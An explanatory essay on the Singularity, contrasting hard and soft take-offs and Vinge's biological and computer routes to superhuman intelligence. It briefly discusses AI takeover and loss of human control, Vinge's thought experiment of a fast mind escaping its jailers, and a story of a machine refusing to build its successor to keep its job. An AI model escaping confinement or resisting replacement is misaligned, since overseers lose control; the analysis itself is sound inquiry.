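# Singularity without a hard take-off: superhuman intelligence from biology or a gradual Cognitive Revolution

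## What do "Singularity" and "hard take-off" mean?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history caused by an intelligence greater than any human's. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, defined it by the arrival of such an intelligence, which he thought might come from biology as well as computing. Popular accounts usually picture a computer program that rewrites itself into something godlike within days and then takes over the world. Under Vinge's definition, the Singularity could also come slowly, through genetics, brain implants, networks of people and machines, or a long improvement in how people think. People disagree about whether such a slow change should be called a Singularity.

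### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered this subject through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Von Neumann, who died in 1957, was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer design. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or indicating who said what, and did not mention superhuman minds. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so no trend can be extrapolated through it.

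Seven years later, the British statistician Irving John Good added a superhuman mind to the idea. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

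Good answered two objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but guessed that it could be ultraintelligent for double the cost. He also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

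### Threshold, loop, speed and outcome

Popular accounts of the Singularity treat a threshold, a feedback loop, a speed and an outcome as one thing, though any one of them could occur without the others.

The threshold is the arrival of an intellect beyond the human, and authors set it at very different levels. Good's machine had to outdo the cleverest individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, requires an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A definition closer to Good's suits biology as well as computing. It counts as superhuman any intellect, whatever it is made of, that clearly exceeds the most able humans across most intellectual work. Such an intellect might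 exist without changing anything. Good cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If he were right, superhuman minds would have existed for ages without designing more intelligent successors, making a sudden leap or taking over.

A feedback loop exists when one intelligence makes a better one, which then does the same. The entry on the Singularity at LessWrong, an online forum, includes loops that run through people with computer-augmented brains or altered genes. Whether a loop explodes, as Good assumed it would, depends on how much each step yields. Suppose that every improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. The process dies out if *k* is below 1, with a total of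 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the loop, such as energy, runs short. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had a feedback loop because each version learned from games that earlier versions had played. Genewein and colleagues mention it as a case where repeated self-improvement levelled off. AlphaZero became superhuman at a few board games but could do nothing else, and humans did not lose control of it.

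Speed is how long the change takes, and a sudden jump doesn't require a loop of self-improvement. AISafety.info, a project that publishes introductions to AI risk, cites the view that ordinary improvement by human engineers could produce a big enough leap before any machine begins to improve itself. It adds that a loop could also be gradual, at least at the start. A sudden jump doesn't have to produce superhuman intelligence either. If a programmer found one missing idea, and within a week machines went from the reasoning of a small child to that of an average adult and stayed there, the change would be extremely fast, but it would involve no superhuman mind, no machines designing machines and no change of government.

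The outcome is who holds control afterwards. The loop does not determine this. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that an explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. A takeover is a loss of human control to another intelligence, which could be sudden or slow, and the other intelligence could be quite mediocre. Over forty years, a government might hand its tax offices and power stations to automated systems no cleverer than a competent clerk, and then find that no official knew how to run the country without them.

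### Hard, soft and "slow"

A take-off, hard or soft, is the transition from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence. A hard take-off lasts hours to weeks and gives little warning. A soft take-off lasts years or decades, and people may disagree afterwards about when it began and ended.

Writers draw the boundaries differently, so a take-off lasting months may or may not count as hard. LessWrong's entry on AI take-off defines a hard take-off as one that takes minutes to months, and lists biological enhancement among the routes that could lead to a soft one. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a fast take-off as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a slow one as taking decades or centuries.

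In more recent writing on AI, "slow" has come to mean something much quicker. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the researcher Tom Davidson's model of what people had been calling a slow take-off. In this model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, draws a similar contrast in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the fast view, AI that has automated its own research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. On the slow view, this process also depends on building robots and factories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

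According to AI Impacts, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a take-off as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, the rate Planned Obsolescence gives for the most advanced economies, doubling takes 35 years.

Part of the trouble is that "slow" in these debates often means "smooth". Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complained that policymakers would take "slow" to mean they had extra time, even when the speaker didn't intend that. A smooth take-off might even finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI would speed up AI research throughout instead of only near the end. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard".

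### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, sorted the meanings of "Singularity" into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), each with a core claim and a strong one. The core claim of accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The core claim of the event horizon, Vinge's school, is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what such a mind will do takes a mind at least as smart. The core claim of the intelligence explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself, is that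 greater intelligence can be used to create still greater intelligence in a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's example was people using brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one other, like fission in a nuclear pile, and progress soon runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For instance, anyone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending the historical growth of computing power is assuming both that superhuman minds are predictable and that they would not speed up progress.

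Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word "Singularity", but it had already appeared in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. The remark by von Neumann that Ulam reported there fits best with accelerating change, the only one of the three schools whose core claim doesn't require a superhuman mind.

Some authors also use "singularity" in a literal mathematical sense. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals and never becomes infinite. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), the intervals add up to two years, at the end of which the quantity is infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The simplest formula for it is *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current time and *T* is the moment at which *x* becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth produces an actual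 singularity, although people now commonly apply the word to the result of any rapid take-off. They add that in finite natural systems, friction typically slows the growth long before *T*, producing an S-shaped curve.

### The IQ scale

Arguments about the biological routes usually use IQ to express how much cleverer than other people a person might be. Test makers give their questions to a large sample of people, rank the results and fit the ranks to a bell-shaped curve centred on 100. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the designers of most IQ tests set it at 15 points. About 68 per cent of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115, and about 95 per cent within two, between 70 and 130. Above that, the proportion of people at each score falls very quickly.

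| IQ | SDs above the mean | Share of people at or above, on a perfect bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |

The bottom rows are calculated from the curve alone. A sample of a few thousand people contains only a handful who score above 145, so test makers have almost nobody to try harder questions on, and real scores may not follow the curve that far out. On the same curve, only one person in about 780 billion would have an IQ of 205, and that is several times the number of people who have ever lived.

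An IQ score is a rank among existing people expressed as a number, and nobody has shown that the step from 145 to 160 represents the same amount of ability as the step from 100 to 115. "Four SDs above the mean" has a fairly clear meaning because such people exist and others can see what they do, but "twenty SDs above the mean", or an IQ of 400, has no settled meaning. It could describe an enormous intellect or one only somewhat better than the best there has been.

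Machines raise a similar problem. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to measure general intelligence above the human level with a finite, practical test. As a theoretical guide, they use the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. The score requires no human sample, but nobody can administer the test because it has infinitely many tasks.

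## What did Vinge say about the routes, the speed and the date?

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote and lectured about the Singularity for about thirty years. From 1993 until at least 2010, he gave the same range of dates for its arrival. His list of routes to superhuman intelligence changed several times over that period, and he thought the transition could take anywhere from a few hours to more than a century.

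### The *Omni* column

In a 2001 interview with the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Vinge recalled that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him there that if anyone ever produced an intelligence equal to a human's, things would very soon be very different, because new ideas would no longer come from us. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its *Singularity* entry.

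In January 1983, Vinge published the idea in a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he later called the column his first in-print "fling at the Singularity". In its best-known passage, he wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," and said that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.

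Vinge didn't specify a route, speed or year there. His only figure comes from a remark that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. This implies that uninterrupted progress would bring the Singularity within about a hundred years. His verb "create" suggests a machine more than an improved person, but it doesn't exclude biology.

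### Four routes

In March 1993 Vinge spoke at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. In the essay he wrote for it, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Its cause would be the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways in which this could happen:

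- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge called work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA). He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because it starts from the human brain, in which the hardest problems have already been solved. He wrote that the internet was moving faster than any other IA project he could think of, and that it might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

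Vinge gave biology much less attention and did not discuss drugs or genes. Most of his suggestions for research involved software and electronics, from human-computer chess teams to electrodes in the optic nerve. His most biological proposal was to give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, which would be electronic. This might in the long run produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

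Having four routes made Vinge more confident that at least one would succeed. How much confidence the number of routes should add depends on whether they could fail separately. Suppose that each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. If all four relied on the same breakthrough, and that breakthrough had a 30 per cent chance, the chance that any of them succeeded could not exceed 30 per cent. Vinge thought that three of his routes depended on better computer hardware.

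### A forecast for computers

Vinge expected greater than human intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. He based this forecast largely on hardware, which had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving later, Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

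The range fits an estimate that he reported later in the essay. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, and that computers might therefore be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, hardware would match the brain after about 15 years (2007) by the first minority's figure and about 50 years (2042) by the second's.

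Vinge did not expect the curve to last long enough for the second case. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and "we might never see a Singularity". This conclusion doesn't follow from the four routes he had listed a few pages earlier. If biology were a separate route, biologists could still improve the human intellect after computers had stalled. He seems to have had only computers in mind at this point.

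Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 is for computers and for people closely connected to them. The calculation doesn't apply to biology, because faster chips don't shorten a pregnancy or a childhood, and Vinge had no trend in drugs, surgery or genes from which to project a date.

He partly closed this gap in notes added to the essay in 2003, which appear in a later printing, *Technological Singularity* (2013). He wrote that biology also depends on computer hardware, "although in an indirect way", but didn't explain the link. Presumably he meant that biologists need computers to read genomes and interpret the results. Cheaper computing could then speed up the research, but a trend in chips still can't be used to date a change that also requires experiments on living things and, for some methods, time for a generation of children to grow up. In the same notes he wrote that 2005 to 2030 still seemed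 reasonable.

In the notes, Vinge also gave what he had come to regard as the strongest argument against a Singularity. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still be unable to organize the parts into anything superhuman. He expressed this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Under the counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software, *S*, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, *H*. In symbols, *S* = *c* log₂ *H*, where *c* is a constant, so each doubling of *H* adds *c* to *S*. A millionfold improvement in hardware is about twenty doublings, so it adds only 20*c*. Exponential progress in chips would therefore produce only steady progress in what computers could do. In 1998 Vinge had admitted that he could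 not say how to measure the effectiveness of software, so the counterpoint described how the forecast might fail but was not evidence that it would.

### Superhumanity or runaway?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called two different things "the essence of the Singularity". He thought von Neumann's remark about accelerating technology described ordinary progress, and added, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. He also wrote that if computers stalled, nothing would wake up and the world would miss out on "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity", by which he meant what Good had called an intelligence explosion.

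Superhuman intelligence could arrive without a runaway. Suppose biologists produced a generation of people far more intelligent than anyone now alive, and these people then took forty years to raise children slightly more intelligent than themselves. Hardly anyone would call such slow progress a runaway.

Vinge probably saw no conflict between superhuman intelligence and rapid progress, because he expected the first to lead to the second. Progress would be much faster once a greater intelligence was driving it, and he saw no reason why it shouldn't include creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale. He compared this to the step from animals to people. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, because selection has to test each change in the real world. People can simulate the world in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster.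 Machines that ran those simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, leave people as far behind as people have left the animals.

The last step is an argument about computers. Exceptionally intelligent people still think with neurons, and might have better ideas without having them any faster. They could use fast computers for their simulations, but so can everyone else. Vinge distinguished a human-like mind that runs faster from one that is better in kind, and his analogy depends mainly on running faster. So he had not derived the date or the speed for a purely biological route.

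Vinge expected the Singularity to approach gradually but arrive abruptly. In the preceding years, machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace more and more quickly. When he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who had only been "tweaking some parameters". He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, we would be in the Post-Human era.

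Elsewhere in the essay he was less definite. He wrote that change would come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but also that developments once thought a million years away would probably happen "in the next century". His most direct forecast of speed was that the Singularity would probably happen faster than any technical revolution so far. The Industrial Revolution took most of a century, so a ten-year transition would easily fit this forecast.

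### The 1998 debate

Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson sought closer criticism of Vinge's idea by inviting 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public debate followed on a mailing list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Creating superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and the resulting progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Neither point requires a particular route or a sudden change. He still believed the transition would be "superfast", but he hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer.

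In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) objected that Vinge had not justified this speed. Many people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge was proposing that it could happen within a few years. Hanson took the argument about simulations to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster, and he found two problems with it. Progress had accelerated greatly from a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

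The first objection is stronger, because if progress could accelerate that much without faster brains, processor speed cannot be the only thing that matters. The same history mildly supports the slower routes, since a society of human brains evidently can speed up. The second objection relies on the record of the computers of 1998, which carried out calculations that people had set them. That record is a poor guide to machines that could do research themselves.

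Vinge answered in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list (Vinge, 1998, *Singularity*). He divided the future into three cases (no Singularity, a hard take-off or a soft one) and added that many different mechanisms could lead to each. He thought that AI had a high possibility of a hard take-off, and that IA might develop slowly and then become explosive. He expected a very "gentle" take-off from what he called the Metaman scenario, after a book by Gregory Stock in which humanity and its technology form a single organism. At an AI conference in 1982, an audience member had told him that this version had already happened, centuries ago.

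He also ranked the outcomes as if he were betting on them, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very hard take-off through a network of many small devices first. Second was no Singularity, because software fails to cope with complexity, and IA and Metaman tied for third. He did not name biology in the ranking, though in the same message he repeated it as one of his four mechanisms from 1993. He did not comment on the speed of biology or the internet, as he did for the other two.

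### A hundred hours

Vinge gave durations for "hard" and "soft" take-offs several times in the next few years, and they varied. In his 2003 notes, he described a hard take-off as one in which the transition to superhuman control takes "just a few hundred hours". A soft one would take decades, "perhaps more than a century". In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to a computing association, he described a hard take-off as taking a few days or hours and a soft one as taking years.

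Vinge defined soft and hard take-offs most carefully in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He said that a soft take-off takes years, and that people may disagree even about when it begins and ends. A hard take-off happens in a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", with no obvious precursors. He didn't name transitions lasting some weeks or months, which fall between the two definitions.

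Vinge's example of a hard take-off was "Blood Music", the Greg Bear story he had cited in 1993 when describing changes that take hours. Bear published it in 1983 and later expanded it into a novel. A researcher turns some of his own white blood cells into tiny computers, and when his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects himself to smuggle them out. The cells multiply, become intelligent, rebuild his body from within and then spread to other people. The superhuman intelligence in the story consists of living cells rather than electronics.

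By contrast, Vinge listed two books about a machine future, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Moravec's *Robot*, under soft take-off. In 1998 he had described Moravec's scenario as one in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition prevails everywhere else. So for Vinge, the choice between biology and machinery did not determine whether the transition would take days or decades.

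"Blood Music" shows how Vinge used his terms, but a short story isn't evidence that biology could move so fast. Bear's example is also little guide to how long genetics or medicine would take, because it differs from the usual proposals for improving people. His cells can change within hours because they reproduce within hours, while human generations are more than twenty years apart. The researcher in the story also becomes a host for another intelligence more than he becomes cleverer himself.

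Vinge wanted a soft take-off and was pessimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. He thought a hard take-off might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or at the climax of an arms race. He recommended intelligence amplification (IA) partly because it could help researchers keep up with events. He conceded that IA might not slow the transition, and he worried about enhanced humans, but he thought it could allow some thoughtful control along the way.

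### Biology in the later lists

After 1993 Vinge added a route he later called Digital Gaia, in which the small processors inside everyday objects form a superhuman network. He kept this and the three computer-based routes in all his later lists, though he changed some of the names. The biological route appeared in only some of those lists.

| Date | Occasion | Place of biology |
|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | NASA symposium | A route of its own |
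| April 2005 | USENIX talk | Absent |
| September 2005 | Accelerating Change talk | One form of IA |
| June 2008 | *IEEE Spectrum* essay | A scenario of its own |
| July 2010 | AI conference talk | Absent |

Vinge probably had not rejected biology when he left it out of his April 2005 talk, because he included it in another talk five months later. In April he was addressing computer specialists, and he organized most of the talk around possible futures for Moore's law. He defined the Singularity there as what follows if hardware keeps improving for long enough to create our successors. In September he said that IA could be either the radical endpoint of research on interfaces or "the outcome of bioscience research", and he illustrated the second with two of his own stories.

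In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a February 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) wrote that we could plausibly "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. "Become" leaves room for biology, but he expected this to happen "in the fairly near future". He then imagined a world without the Singularity, in which elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes in 2040 ask where it is.

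In the same talk, Vinge thought it reasonable that in 20,000 or 50,000 years our species would at some point become "something greater", "even without the Singularity". This suggests that a change could be too slow to count as a Singularity, even if it produced beings greater than us. The evidence is thin, because he didn't say whether "something greater" meant more intelligent. If it did, he excluded an improvement spread over 20,000 years, whereas his 2003 notes had allowed a transition of more than a century.

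Vinge again treated biology as a separate route in *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* listed the essay's five scenarios, any of which Vinge thought could happen by 2030. In the biomedical one, people become more intelligent because medicine makes their brains work better. This is narrower than his 1993 wording, which would also cover breeding or genetically selecting more intelligent children.

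In the essay, he also described a hard take-off in which researchers are trying variations on a general theory when one experiment "finally gets things right" and the result transforms the world within hours. Gizmodo said Vinge considered this the probable course of events. But in the passage it quoted, "probably" refers to deliberate research as the cause, and Vinge wrote only of "the possibility of hard takeoff".

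Vinge gave two reasons for taking that possibility seriously. The first was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread around the internet within minutes in January 2003. The second was the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. Slammer is good evidence that software can copy itself very quickly, but the worm didn't improve as it spread, and an improved brain can't be sent over a network. The first humans did outpace other animals, but this took many thousands of years, and the analogy alone doesn't show that a similar change could happen in hours.

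Other people's introductions to Vinge's ideas often left out the biological route. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of Vinge's 2007 talk, Long Now Foundation co-founder Stewart Brand wrote that artificial intelligences would drive the transformation and soar beyond human capacity "with shocking suddenness", but he did not mention that people might become superhuman themselves. An introduction to the 2008 issue, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), began with the first computer of greater than human intelligence and went on to generations of machines that succeed one another in weeks or days. Vinge had encouraged this picture in a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, where he spoke only of machines as smart as humans, followed soon by smarter ones.

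In July 2010, Vinge (2010) told a conference on applications of AI that friends were asking whether the Singularity was on schedule. He still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, within the same range of 2005 to 2030. But he now thought it might resemble the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years, about half a billion years ago. He wrote that the coming era could see as much variety and change "in decades". That is much longer than the hundred hours of 2005, though he may have been describing what would follow the first superhuman minds rather than how long they would take to arrive.

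The routes in this talk were AI, IA, computer networks plus humanity, and Digital Gaia. Vinge still allowed that we might "become" the superhuman creatures, and that IA could proceed gradually. Under IA, however, he wrote that biological life has its virtues but "in this context, biological life doesn't have legs". He gave no argument for this, but in discussing networks he observed that the human side can never exceed a few billion people, while the machines have much more room to grow. He may therefore have meant that biology could produce the first superhuman minds but could not keep up with machines afterwards.

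## Does any superhuman intelligence count as a Singularity?

Vinge listed biology among the routes to the Singularity, but he based his estimates of its timing and speed on computers. Whether a slow biological change could count depends on whether a Singularity requires more than a superhuman mind. According to LessWrong's entry, some people use the word for a time of very fast change and others for the arrival of a mind that surpasses ours. Biology might produce such a mind without any fast change.

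In the 1998 debate, Hanson asked people to discuss Vinge's concept specifically, to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a mailing list message, that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, and that his own question was about the event itself. But people need to agree which event they mean before they can settle the facts about it, and writers on the Singularity have meant at least four different events.

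### Four definitions

The least demanding definition is a threshold. The Singularity Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Its statement *What is the Singularity?*, republished on a blog in 2010, listed genetic engineering, biological augmentation of the brain, brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation as possible routes alongside AI. It did not require a runaway process: "One mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity." An earlier version, quoted in Nova's *The Singularity Institute* (2004), described the event as surpassing an upper limit on intelligence that had held since our species arose. Applying this definition would require comparing the new mind with the ablest people across many kinds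 of intellectual work. The word "technological" excludes a genius born by luck, and "significantly" excludes a person who only slightly beats the previous record.

A second definition adds a feedback loop. In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that "Runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". He included both a slow loop between technology and intelligence, which he thought could last a generation, and a very fast one in which a program rewrites itself. His Institute later disagreed, writing that the key moment was the arrival of a smarter mind, not of a self-improving one. Under Yudkowsky's definition, nobody could tell on the day the first superhuman mind appeared whether a Singularity had begun, because an observer would need to watch several rounds of improvement to estimate whether each one leads, on average, to at least one more.

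Vinge is the main source for a third definition, based on unpredictability. In his 1993 essay, he called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his replies to the symposium, he said he had borrowed the metaphor from general relativity. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, not one where something becomes infinite. He noticed that the commenters objected most often to unknowability. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that a superhuman world would be less knowable than past worlds have been.

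The physicist Michael Nielsen rightly objected that predicting something doesn't require certainty, only a reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. We already have such reasons from physics, since even a superhuman mind presumably could not send signals faster than light. Nick Bostrom also had a good objection. He thought that making unpredictability part of the definition created a mental block, because if nobody could foresee any consequences, nobody would have a reason to try to steer the Singularity towards a good outcome.

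The milder version can be tested by asking forecasters about the world twenty years ahead and later checking whether their predictions have become less accurate. But a decline in accuracy would not prove that a superhuman mind was responsible. The Singularity Institute itself observed that people in the fifteenth century could not have predicted the twentieth, even though human brains had not changed in between.

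The fourth definition is based on the rate of change. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes Kurzweil's description of a future period in which "the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its effects so profound, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This wording doesn't mention a new kind of mind, but according to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil also wrote that advances before the date he gave for the Singularity would not qualify, because they would not yet involve a profound expansion of intelligence. A purer example is Fabius Maximus' *Prepare for the next singularity. It will change everything*, which counts fire, agriculture, writing and the industrial revolution as past singularities. Anyone using this definition has to choose what to measure, and the choice can decide whether a period counts as a Singularity, since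 computing power might double every year while the number of houses or the length of a medical trial hardly changes.

Some writers combine several of these requirements. Transpolitica defines the Singularity as a radical discontinuity in history, set off by AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasting perhaps a decade at most, and with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This definition rules out a biological Singularity.

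### A dog's mind at high speed

Setting a threshold also requires specifying in what way a mind must exceed ours. Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. In one week of the jailers' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to think of a way out. Vinge called this superiority in speed alone "weak superhumanity".

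Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say what the extra quality was, so he used the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. He clearly expected that a thousand years of a dog's life would not add up to any human insight, though he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

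The comparison with a dog shows that speed does little for a mind that can't build on its earlier thoughts. People can, so the same may not be true of us. The Singularity Institute calculated that at a million times human speed, the time between Socrates and the present would pass in under twenty-two hours. In those centuries, people with ordinary brains developed modern mathematics, physics and medicine. A single fast mind would lack their laboratories and variety of opinions, but a thousand years of human thought would surely achieve more than a thousand years of a dog's.

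In his symposium, Hanson doubted that the gap between dogs and people would be repeated between people and superhuman minds. He attributed the gap to general language, which lets people express and pass on an open-ended range of ideas. A goldfish can't understand us because it seems incapable of any abstract understanding, but people can understand abstractly, so a better mind could explain at least some of its thinking to them. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. If Hanson was right, strong superhumanity might differ from ordinary intelligence only in degree, as a very good mathematician differs from a poor one.

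The Singularity Institute's threshold requires the strong kind of superhuman intelligence. The Institute considered faster thought unimportant compared with better thought, and noted that humans evolved from other primates without their brains becoming a thousand times faster. Vinge was less strict. He wrote in 1998 that if people copied into computers only became faster, they would not become much greater within themselves, but that to the outside world "a form of superhumanity would exist".

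The answer can depend on how examiners set the time limit. A very fast mind of average ability will beat almost everyone if they go by the clock on the wall, but it will rank in the middle if they allow each candidate the same number of hours of thought.

People with biologically improved brains would presumably think at about the usual speed, so their advantage, even if small, would be of the strong kind. A brain emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would have a huge advantage of the weak kind. It is therefore misleading to treat "weak" and "strong" as lower and higher levels on a single scale.

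### Four cases

The definitions give different answers in particular cases. The table assumes that technology produced the new intelligence in each case and that nothing else changed.

| Case | Threshold | Runaway | Unpredictability | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person somewhat cleverer than anyone who has lived | Borderline | No | No | No |
| A thousand people 7 SD above the mean | Borderline for each of them | Possible, but slow through children | Mild form at most | Perhaps faster in some fields |
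| One emulation of an ordinary brain at 1,000 times human speed | Yes if speed counts, otherwise no | Only if it can improve emulations | Mild form at most | Much faster thought, less effect on experiments |
| A network of ordinary people and machines that out-thinks any individual | Yes, if the network counts as one mind | Possible, if it can improve itself | Mild form likely | Depends on its size and work |

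The single clever person would probably have some surprising ideas. Einstein did too, but someone in 1900 who knew nothing of relativity could still have made useful forecasts about railways or the population of France. The clever person might spend her career trying to produce someone cleverer still, but even if she succeeded, one cycle of intelligence producing greater intelligence would have taken a working lifetime.

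On a perfect bell curve, the cleverest of a hundred billion people, roughly the number who have ever lived, would be about 6.7 SDs above the mean. A person at 7 SDs would be only four or five IQ points higher. The curve may well fail that far out, but if it holds, the second case is little more than a thousand instances of the first.

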